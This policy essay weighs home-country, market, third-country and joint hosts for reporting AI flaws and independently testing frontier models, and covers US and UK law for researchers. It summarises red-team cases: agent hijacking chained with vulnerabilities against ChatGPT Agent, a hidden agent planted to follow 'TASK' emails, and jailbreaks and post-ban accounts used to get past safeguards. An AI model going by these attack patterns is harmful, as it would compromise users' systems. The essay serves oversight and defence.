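# Which country should host disclosure and independent evaluation of frontier AI models

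## What the institutions would do and who does it now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of mostly American companies build these models, but people use them nearly everywhere. A failure in one can therefore do harm in a country whose government has little authority over the company that built it.

Developers test their own models before release. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that presents a shared system for reporting AI flaws, argues that this is not enough, because billions of people use general-purpose AI, often in settings its developers never had in mind, and developers cannot find every critical flaw on their own. Outsiders have to look for flaws too, and they need somewhere to report what they find, some assurance that nobody will punish them for looking, and in many cases access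 to the model before its public release.

The institutions that provide disclosure and independent evaluation could be based in the developers' home country, in each country that uses the models, or in a third country, or they could be part of a joint international body. The home country is the one whose law governs a company's headquarters, which for most leading developers is the United States. The choice looks different for each job these institutions would do, so it helps to consider the jobs separately first.

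### Three functions

One job is to receive reports of flaws and coordinate the response. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone to violate a safety or security policy. The term covers more than software vulnerabilities. If a prompt can get a model to explain how to culture a pathogen, the model has a flaw, even if all its code runs as intended. Longpre and colleagues distinguish flaws from incidents, which are events that have already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The distinction matters when choosing a host country, because an incident happens in a particular place with its own police and regulators, while a flaw in a model exists wherever the model runs.

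The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, which AI researchers adopted from software security. The finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw, and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. If only one company is affected, this can be done by email. But some attacks work on many companies' models, and, as Longpre and colleagues point out, companies that receive a report do not by default pass it on, so the finder has to write to each separately. A clearinghouse would receive the finder's report, grade it, inform every affected developer and manage publication.

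Protecting the people who make the reports is a separate job. Someone who probes a model for weaknesses may be breaking the developer's terms of use, and may lose an account, face a lawsuit or, in some countries, risk prosecution. A safe harbour is a legal rule or company promise that good-faith research will not lead to any of these. Because it is more a rule than an organisation, a country cannot host it in quite the way it hosts a laboratory. Company promises also have limits, because no developer can waive criminal law. If a tester gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material, merely possessing the evidence may be a crime.

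The remaining job is to test models and publish the results. In an independent evaluation, the developer neither employs nor controls the testers. They look for problems deliberately, for example by measuring whether a model can break into a computer network or how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. Their work is most useful when they have pre-release access (permission to test a model before the public can use it), because the developer can still change the model easily. Publication is a separate decision, and an institution can stop publishing while it continues to operate. The American government's testing centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

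### One flaw from discovery to publication

In July 2025 a team at the same American centre tried to attack ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the attack. The team used early access to the product to learn the system's architecture, and later attacked the released version. It found two security vulnerabilities, but at first thought them useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would block them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker feeds the agent their own instructions, and the full chain worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

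The team told OpenAI immediately. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day and published its account on 12 September 2025.

Testing here covers everything up to the working attack. Reporting covers the message to OpenAI, the fix and the later publication, and it was easy because only one company had anything to repair. The team didn't need protection because it was working under an agreement with OpenAI.

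The value of such an agreement is clearer in the British half of the same account. From May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes and versions of the models without some of their guardrails, and let it see the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts for suspicious behaviour. It adds that anyone developing such attacks on the ordinary product would probably trip the monitors and be banned. That is reassuring about criminals, but it applies equally to an honest researcher without a contract, whereas government testers in effect already have a private safe harbour.

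Outsiders already report flaws, and developers sometimes fix them quickly. The security company Zenity found a way to plant a hidden agent in a victim's ChatGPT account. The agent would follow instructions in emails whose subject line began with "TASK" and email the results to the attacker. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw within days. But Zenity has an established reputation, and its finding concerned a single product. A student whose attack works on models from three developers in two countries would need the clearinghouse and the safe harbour much more.

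OpenAI's account is also self-reported. It describes two vulnerabilities that the company fixed in a day, and more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI, some of which led to fixes in the product, enforcement or classifier training. It does not give the time each of those later fixes took, or list any reported problems that remained open. An evaluator that publishes its own findings could fill that gap, if its host country allows it.

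### What "hosting" can mean

The host of an institution, in the sense that matters most here, is the country where it has its legal seat and whose government can therefore fund, direct or close it. But people who propose to "host" an institution in Britain or Geneva may mean its legal seat, its funding, its staff, the power to compel access to models, or the storage of sensitive reports, and these can be split between countries.

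In American software security, one organization already runs an institution while another funds it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University handles vulnerability reports that involve several vendors. Its sponsor is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US government, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database*. CISA is also the sole sponsor of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the worldwide catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which the non-profit MITRE runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. In both cases the operator and the funder are in the same country, but a foreign government or several governments could just as well provide the money.

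Control of an institution can also shift away from the body that formally houses it. The American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the AP.

AISI is the clearest example of a host that has nearly everything except secure access to models. It is based, funded and staffed in Britain, but the models it tests belong to companies that answer to another government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, when the administration reversed itself, according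 to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Other countries, by contrast, can use AISI's testing methods without anyone's permission, since AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect. Several other national institutes use it.

Storage gets less attention than it should. A collection of unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker, and the government of the country where it is stored may be able to demand access. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the danger from attackers and designed FLARE-AI with it in mind, so the system has no central store. A reporter can generate the report locally and then choose which developers, agencies and databases receive a copy. The location of the reporting tool therefore hardly matters, but the problem remains because each recipient keeps its own copy under its own country's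 law.

A country that wants to test dangerous capabilities at home needs people who can contain accidents at short notice. During one AISI evaluation of OpenAI models, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, staff stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI also describes an incident at another of its outside evaluators, the company Irregular.

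### Where the developers are

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs just to the south. The home country of the most capable closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service, is usually the United States.

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's frontier models, is hard to assign to one country because its headquarters are in London and its parent company is in California. British law covers its offices and many of its researchers, while its owner is under American law. AISI has a research agreement with the company. An American request to keep new models from British testers could apply to a model that people in London helped build.

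China is the larger complication. Its companies make the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these are close enough to the frontier that disclosure and evaluation should cover them. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

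No government can delay a foreign evaluator's access to an open-weight model that is already on the internet, and the American centre has assessed models from both DeepSeek and Z.ai. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent for all its users in a day, but Z.ai cannot repair the copies of its models that other people have downloaded, so private disclosure is much less useful for open-weight models. A rule that reports go to the developer's home country would, if applied evenly, send reports of flaws in DeepSeek's models to an institution in China, which few of those who favour the rule for American companies are likely to want.

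### The bodies that exist now

No existing body does all three jobs. Some handle reports, some test models, and protection is mostly left to legislatures and the companies.

- CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon, coordinates disclosure between finders and vendors. Its notices for September 2026 include flaws in AI software, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, but these are ordinary software bugs, and not cases of a model misbehaving.
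- CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, pays for CERT/CC and CVE and also takes security incident reports directly.
- The US centre, the American government's model-testing body, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name already in use in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), on 12 October. It tests under voluntary agreements with developers.
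- AISI, a directorate of the British science ministry with more than 100 technical staff, tests frontier models for risks to national security and public safety, also by agreement.
- The EU AI Office, in the European Commission, is a regulator as well as an evaluator. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, drew the contrast early: the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, while the AI Office had the whole EU market to regulate.
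- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency in Athens, runs a European database of software vulnerabilities. It is the nearest European counterpart to the American reporting bodies.
- INESIA, France's institute for evaluating AI and its security, dates from early 2025. It coordinates existing state bodies and is not a new agency with a laboratory of its own.
- Private evaluators include the non-profit METR in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research in Britain. They too depend on developers for early access.

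### Four possible arrangements

Under a home-country host, one American institution, or a small group of them, would take reports and test models on behalf of everyone. CERT/CC and CVE already handle software vulnerabilities in roughly this way. The US centre is the obvious candidate for models, but its mandate would need rewriting. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is also supposed to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A user in Brazil might reasonably wonder whether it would put those interests ahead of theirs.

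If each market had its own host, every country or bloc that uses the models would run its own reporting channel and tests, and could require developers to give it access to their models as a condition of sale. The EU comes closest to this arrangement, with the AI Office and ENISA. Developers would face many versions of the same test unless governments agreed on mutual recognition, accepting each other's tests in place of their own.

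A third-country host would be based outside the developers' home country and serve users well beyond its own borders. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see AISI in something like this role, as an "honest broker" that belongs to neither AI superpower. But AISI is part of a British ministry, and it acts as a market host when it tests a model to protect people in Britain. It becomes a third-country host to the extent that others rely on its results.

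A joint arrangement could be a single international body with its own staff and legal status, or a network of national institutes that share the work but stay based in their own countries. Only the network exists. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It has published practices and open questions on how to measure AI systems. This is much less than testing a model jointly and publishing a verdict. On the reporting side, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards.

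The three functions need not all be arranged the same way. A researcher in Nairobi could report a flaw to a clearinghouse in Pittsburgh, rely on Kenyan law and a Californian company's promise for protection, and look up the model's test results in London.

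## The case for and against the developers' home country

The heads of three leading developers have each published a plan for regulating frontier models, and all three would have the United States set the terms for a body with international reach. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

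All three men run companies that such a body would test. Critics quoted by Axios fear regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its biggest firms. The arguments for the home country therefore deserve careful checking, but some are good.

### What the home country can offer

The home country's most obvious advantage is that its government can compel developers to disclose information. Outsiders see only what a developer chooses to show them, and only a government with authority over the company's offices, staff and servers can order it to show more. The evaluator should therefore be based in the country whose courts can enforce such an order.

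So far the American government has mostly declined to use this power for testing. The US centre's agreements are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that companies can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, but these documents don't give outside evaluators access to the models.

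OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a law requiring the most capable models to go through the US centre before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

The best reply to the argument from compulsion is that a country can have power over developers based elsewhere. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that frontier models would eventually have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy them in the US market, and the rule could apply whatever their country of origin. That power comes from having many customers, which the EU also has. Defenders of the home country can answer that market power only lets a country keep a product out, and gives it little control over a model that the company uses internally or hasn't yet offered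 for sale. A small country that refused a leading model would mostly hurt its own users. The argument from compulsion is therefore strong for unreleased models, if the home country passes the necessary law, but much weaker for models already on sale.

Another advantage is expertise. Testing well whether a model would help to build a biological or nuclear weapon requires knowledge that governments keep secret. The American government has that knowledge and staff cleared to use it, and its testers are in the same country as the engineers who can explain an odd result. Tests there should therefore be better and quicker than elsewhere. OpenAI emphasizes the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, and Hassabis would involve the US National Labs.

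This argument is persuasive about secrets, but it favours the American security agencies more than the US centre. The centre's job was to lead unclassified evaluations, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The executive order created a separate, classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to fall under it. The NSA spies as well as defends, so a foreign user might wonder whether it would want every flaw fixed promptly. Other governments also have secrets. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, so America isn't the only country able to test models for nuclear dangers.

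Secrecy also makes results harder to publish. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and coauthors Tabassi and Duffy warn that national-security designations expand when nobody defines their limits. They would let a small group with security clearance use government intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them. Results would be sorted from the start into public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of what the model can do.

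Being close to the engineers seems to matter less than having an agreement with the company. OpenAI acted on reports from AISI in Britain as well as from the American team.

Another argument for secrecy is that records of unfixed flaws, or of how to draw a dangerous ability out of a model, should stay in one country because every additional institution that holds them could leak them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) warns of such leaks and adds that companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares their information too widely. If each institution had, say, a 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the risk of a leak would be 2% with one holder and about 18% with ten independent holders.

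But that calculation treats all holders as equal. An institution with pre-release access to every leading developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable espionage targets, as Nguyen and colleagues note, so it would probably be more likely than average to lose a file, and a successful thief would get everything at once. Restricting what each institution holds, wherever it is, might limit the damage better. The calculation does count against sending every unfixed flaw to every national institute, but few people propose that.

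Developers also worry that each country with its own tests adds paperwork, delay and possibly contradictory demands, and occupies engineers who could be working on safety. With a single host, companies would face only one set of demands. Thurnherr accepts most of this reasoning but concludes that institutes should instead share standards and methods so that developers don't face conflicting expectations.

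That seems right, because several hosts can apply one standard. OpenAI asks for common standards that would make audits "interoperable" across jurisdictions, and says that good evaluation requires several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper. The *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, argues more generally that different rules can achieve similar results. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, the EU relies on legal compliance, while the south-east Asian bloc ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users. But somebody has to establish that two tests are equivalent, and governments can take years to agree on such things, so a single host is faster until they do.

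### Whose interests the host serves

The main objection to the home country as host is that it gains tax revenue, jobs and military power from its developers' success. Its government will therefore be tempted to go easy on them, and it controls the evaluator's budget and senior appointments. Other countries shouldn't have to rely on that evaluator alone.

Two US government documents provide direct evidence of the stake. In its 2025 statement, the Commerce Department tells the US centre to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards", in the same list of duties as its safety tests. The executive order of June 2026 refers to "global AI dominance". *AI regulation*, a paper that models regulation as a game between governments and companies, describes one way the temptation could work. A company that escapes strict rules by moving can share some of the gains with the jurisdiction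 that takes it in, which gives the local regulator a reason to stay lenient. Industry funding, as in Hassabis's plan, would add a second conflict. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

One reply is that a soft evaluator would be bad for business. American companies can sell more if foreign customers trust an American certificate, and they lose that benefit if the evaluator approves models without proper scrutiny. This is plausible over ten years, but perhaps less so in the week before a big release. Another reply is that the US government has been willing to act against its own companies. In June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend a model. Sexton suspects favouritism, since OpenAI had a model with similar abilities and was treated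 very differently. If so, political control can make an evaluator too harsh as well as too lenient, and foreigners cannot tell which they are getting.

The strongest reply to the concern about home-country bias is that other hosts have interests too. A European evaluator could help European companies by finding fault with American models. Moving the institution abroad might only replace one bias with another. That is a better argument for having several evaluators than for choosing the American one.

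A related objection is that governments answer to their own citizens, while most of the people a flaw could hurt may live elsewhere. A host will therefore spend less on testing than would be best for the world, and may neglect dangers that mainly affect foreigners.

Circular A-4 is a White House document that explains how US federal agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of their rules. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a revision allowed agencies to count effects on non-citizens living abroad in some cases. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson 2025) recounts that the White House finalised the revision in November 2023 and rescinded it under a new president in January 2025. This suggests that whether Americans count harm to foreigners depends on who is in office, though the evidence is indirect because the circular covers regulations, not voluntary model tests.

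There is a respectable case for counting only domestic costs and benefits. Blomquist (2025), who reviewed the revision for the government, held in *Advice on Guidance* that the main analysis should cover costs and benefits to US citizens and residents within the country's borders. But he allowed that Americans might be willing to pay for a wider count if it made international agreements more likely, although its value would depend on uncertain negotiations and compliance. On that view, a host concerned only with its own people could still have reason to consider foreigners' interests, as long as their governments offered something in return.

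Defenders of the home country as host can also argue that foreigners often benefit whether or not anyone considers their interests. When OpenAI fixes a flaw in a model that runs on its own servers, every user gets the fix. But testers have to look for the flaw first, and they have less reason to check whether a safeguard still works when the user writes in Bengali.

### Who should pay for testing

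To illustrate the problem of cost, suppose that a flaw would cost the world 200 if nobody found it, and that 25% of the harm, or 50, would fall on the host. A test costs 40 and has a 60% chance of finding the flaw in time to prevent all the harm.

Testing saves the host an expected 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is less than the price of 40, so the host won't pay for it alone. The expected saving for the whole world is 0.6 × 200 = 120, which is the usual argument for burden-sharing. The other countries gain 90 from the test, and if they contribute 10, the host breaks even without the institution having to move.

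The value of a second tester depends on how much it differs from the first. The first tester has a 0.4 chance of missing the flaw. If the second is fully independent, it still has a 0.6 chance of catching a flaw the first missed, so it adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 200 = 48 and is worth its cost. If the two use similar methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws. If that lowers the second tester's chance of catching what the first missed to 0.4, it adds only 0.4 × 0.4 × 200 = 32, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

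| Illustrative test | Chance of finding a flaw still undiscovered | Gain to a country with 25% of the harm | Gain to the world | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | 0.6 | 30 | 120 | 40 |
| A second, independent tester | 0.6 | 12 | 48 | 40 |
| A second tester with similar methods | 0.4 | 8 | 32 | 40 |

With these numbers, the second tester has to catch at least half of what the first one missed to justify the cost. The second test is also harder to fund. A host would pay for the first test by itself if it bore a third of the harm, and the United States may well bear that much for some flaws. The countries sharing the cost of the second test would together have to bear five-sixths of the harm to make it worthwhile for them, even if the two tests were fully independent. Almost every country would have to join, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

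The numbers are also based on the assumption that finding a flaw prevents all of the harm. This is roughly fair for a model that its developer can repair centrally, but too optimistic for one that people have already downloaded. If finding the flaw prevented only half of the harm, the first test would be worth 60 to the world and an independent second test 24.

Thurnherr warns about the same loss of independence, though the paper only lists the problem and doesn't analyse it. Institutes that share too much, or try too hard to avoid duplicating each other's work, could drift into a research "monoculture", with all of them relying on the same methods and missing the same flaws. Thurnherr also worries about lock-in, since a strategy is harder to correct after several institutes have adopted it. These concerns conflict with the wish to give developers one set of demands, because common standards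 make a second test cheaper for the company but can also make it less useful. A sensible compromise might be to agree on what to test for and how to report it, while leaving each institute to design some of its own attacks.

### What happens if the host fails

Another reason for duplication is that countries should not all depend on one host. If they rely on a single institution, anything that stops its work leaves them all without a tester, and foreigners don't get a vote on its budget or survival. Users of the CVE catalogue faced this risk in 2025, when its American funding nearly lapsed. An institution could also stay open but be unable to do its job. Sexton puts the US centre's budget at $15 million and says that it needs at least $100 million a year.

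Supporters of an American host reply that the country can provide its own backup assessors. OpenAI wants the US centre to certify and support private assessors, and some American universities and non-profits already assess models. With enough assessors, the closure of any one would matter little.

That would help against incompetence or a lack of money, but less against a government order, because all of these bodies are subject to the same law. A foreign institute that runs the same tests on the same software as the American one adds little to the chance of finding a flaw, but Washington can't close it. Washington can still interfere with its access to unreleased models, as AISI discovered in September 2026. Full protection would require a second host with its own methods and its own right of access, and few countries could provide both.

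The last objection is that other governments would have to trust the home-country evaluator's findings despite the conflicts of interest. An outsider can't check a test without the version of the model that the testers used, their tasks and their records, and the evaluator may have to keep all of these confidential. Other governments therefore need their own testers, or at least observers at the tests.

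Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They propose reserving seats on it for allied governments from the beginning. This is probably the best reply that supporters of the home country have, and it requires few concessions. A seat would let an ally see how the body reached a verdict and object to it. Reserved seats wouldn't help the many countries that America doesn't consider allies, and a representative who learns something classified may be unable to tell anyone at home.

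Moving the evaluator to another country wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If an institute in Geneva kept its records secret, Brazil would be no better informed than before. Publishing the methods does more, since others can then rerun many of the tests on the released model. To check what the testers found in an early version with its guardrails removed, they would still need access to that version.

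### Two claims of sovereignty

Governments on both sides of this question appeal to sovereignty but mean different things by it. Some claim that a state may control technology made on its soil, including whether it leaves the country and who sees it first. Others claim that a state may check what companies sell on its territory. Most governments accept both claims in principle, and a government can make both at once. For example, Hassabis's standards body would test foreign models before they entered the American market.

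The claims are compatible as long as the home country lets the product and the necessary information out. They conflict when another country wants to test a model before its people use it, and the home country won't let foreigners see it yet. Both are within their rights, because the home country can control its exports and the importing country can refuse a model it couldn't check. But the right to refuse a product doesn't include a right to examine it in advance. The importing country will probably either go without the model or give in and admit it untested.

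A European demand for pre-release access would probably meet American resistance, judging by two transatlantic disputes over technology, though neither was about testing models. In August 2025 President Trump threatened retaliation against foreign taxes and rules that affected American technology companies, which he said were no longer the world's "piggy bank" or "doormat". The European Commission's chief spokesperson replied that the EU and its members had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on their territory (Euronews, 2025). *EU defends digital tax approach* (Gray and Van Campenhout, Reuters) reports that the Commission repeated the claim in June 2026 in a dispute over digital taxes.

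Sovereignty is less useful to small countries. Kenya has the same right as the EU to check what companies sell to its people, but it has a smaller market to bargain with and fewer specialists to do the checking. It can exercise that right only by pooling its efforts with other countries or using someone else's results. The home country's claim to control models is harder to apply to Google DeepMind, because Britain and the United States could each make that claim.

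### What to make international, and what to share

The arguments so far favour the home country for some tasks but not others, so it would help to have a general test for which tasks countries should handle together. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) offers a test based on four factors that give states a reason to cooperate on an issue, and applies it to nine policy areas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same four factors and explains them briefly.

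- Cross-border externalities are effects that one country's decisions have on people in another. A flaw that a Californian company leaves unfixed can hurt someone in Lagos.
- Regulatory arbitrage means that companies relocate to avoid stricter rules. It gives countries a reason to agree on a minimum standard, so that none of them gains by undercutting the rest.
- Uneven governance capacity means that some states can't do the work on their own. Few could staff a laboratory to test frontier models.
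- Interoperability is the ability of different national systems to work together. If two countries grade the same flaw differently, a developer may not know how urgently to fix it.

Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international work on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that provide computing power, and tracing where content came from. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. Testing and reporting are therefore among the better candidates for cooperation. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, gives a further reason to cooperate on incidents. It argues that some events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), call for escalation before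 anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little time to act and no single actor can see the whole danger.

This is good evidence against a purely American system that shares nothing. It doesn't establish that the host should be an international body, since "internationalising" evaluation could mean anything from a common reporting format to a joint laboratory. The factors should also be used with some restraint. The economist Dani Rodrik notes in *Putting Global Governance in Its Place* that even education policy and speed limits have effects across borders, so such effects alone can't settle what should be global. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists drawbacks of cooperation, including lost sovereignty, less experimentation with different rules and slow negotiations. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Cihon, Maas and Kemp, was cautious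 for similar reasons and advised monitoring existing efforts for a while to see whether they would organise themselves.

Thurnherr considers the narrower question of what the British and American institutes should tell the international network of institutes. Thurnherr argues that they should share information by default if it is not commercially sensitive and could not advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked. If information fails either test, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They should decide doubtful cases individually.

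| Thurnherr's tier | What falls into it |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research; test results once a model is out; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed testing methods |
| "High Trust": withhold from the network | Test results and model access before release; model weights and trade secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

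The tiers make good sense for the two institutes, whose interests the paper is meant to serve. They are less reassuring for other countries, which would get the standards and the software but no warning before a dangerous model came out, when a warning would be most useful. Thurnherr describes the framework as provisional and expects it to change if, for example, the institutes gain the power to compel companies to share information. The institutes would then have less reason to worry about annoying the companies, but leaks would be as dangerous as before.

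Reports of unfixed flaws don't appear in any of the tiers. Most of them would count as "High Trust" under Thurnherr's two questions. Yet the same attack may work on American, French and Chinese models. A clearinghouse would have to choose who gets a report based on who can fix the flaw, and some of those people will work for companies that its host government regards as rivals.

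## Whose law protects researchers and binds developers

A clearinghouse can only pass on flaws that someone was willing to look for. Whether testing a model is legal depends on where the tester lives, where the company and its computers are, and what terms the tester accepted when opening an account. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws to stop people from breaking into computers, long before anyone could make a program misbehave by typing an ordinary sentence, so how they apply to AI models is often unclear.

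### The United States

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and companies can also sue under it. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, which publishes standard safe-harbour terms, the policy resulted from years of conversation between prosecutors and hackers.

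The policy makes prison unlikely for somebody who finds an ordinary software bug and reports it. But it only instructs federal prosecutors, so it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it without Congress. The policy also covers only security research. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law point out that people test AI for discrimination, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate images too, and that this testing may not count as security research. When they wrote, the Justice Department was still considering whether to protect people who disclose AI flaws.

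Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office reconsiders a list of temporary exemptions, one of which is for good-faith security research. In the round that ended in 2024, AI researchers asked for another exemption to cover research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote in favour of protecting such research, but the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the office, rejected the petition.

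The reasons for the refusal were good news for researchers, though. The Copyright Office concluded that several common techniques don't violate Section 1201 in the first place, so nobody needs an exemption to use them:

- writing jailbreak prompts or injecting instructions to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how many requests a user can send

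A company that threatens to sue under Section 1201 over a jailbreak may therefore have no case. Geiger and Chopra, who credit the Hacking Policy Council's lobbying for this clarification, don't oversell it. A researcher who breaks encryption to measure discrimination, for example, probably still violates the section, because the existing exemption is for security. A technique that is fine under Section 1201 can also still create legal risk under the CFAA. Opening a second account after a ban looks like the riskiest of the three, since a ban fairly clearly withdraws the company's permission.

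The Copyright Office opened its next round on 9 June 2026, the first since the refusal. By early September it had received four petitions to renew the security exemption for 2027 to 2030, with no recorded opposition. *Policy Pulse* expected the renewal to go through. Renewal would keep the exemption as it is, so extending it to AI research that isn't about security would take a separate petition.

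For most testers, a lawsuit or a ban is probably a more realistic worry than prison. Developers' terms of service usually restrict attempts to get around safeguards, and a company can sue for breach of contract even if no crime took place. Amazon won a temporary order under the CFAA against Perplexity, whose browser includes an AI agent that can act on websites for its user. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's servers. But the court limited its ruling to the CFAA and its Californian equivalent, and left Amazon free to pursue its contract and tort claims.

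This affects testers who use automated tools, as most serious ones now do. If a tester's agent sends ten thousand hostile prompts overnight, the tester probably counts as the person who accessed the model, and can't blame the company that made the agent.

An American clearinghouse could also face liability for sharing reports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects organisations that share information for cybersecurity purposes, but Congress has kept it in force through short extensions, the latest of which expires on 11 December 2026. Even if Congress renews it, the act may not cover reports of flaws unrelated to security, so a clearinghouse that told developers about a prompt that produces racist hiring advice might not be protected.

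### Britain

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is meant to secure "computer material against unauthorised access or modification", and has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* reports that in May 2026 the government announced it would update the act through a National Security Bill, which the briefing notes said would "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reported that the bill was still "forthcoming" on 3 December, so the law hasn't changed.

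The defence may help few people when it comes. According to sources briefed on the plan, cited in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, it would cover only scans of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, so they couldn't confirm it was real or assess how serious it was. They would also have to be British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 people in the sector.

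Even those 300 would gain little from it if they wanted to test AI models, because writing a jailbreak isn't scanning. The duty to stop would be a particular problem, since an attack on a model can work once and fail the next time. The American team that attacked ChatGPT Agent found that its attack worked about half the time, which it could not have learned by stopping at the first success. Researchers would also have to do the tests personally, and the government hasn't said whether an AI agent working for an accredited person would qualify.

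The government worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The concern is reasonable, but the industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal.

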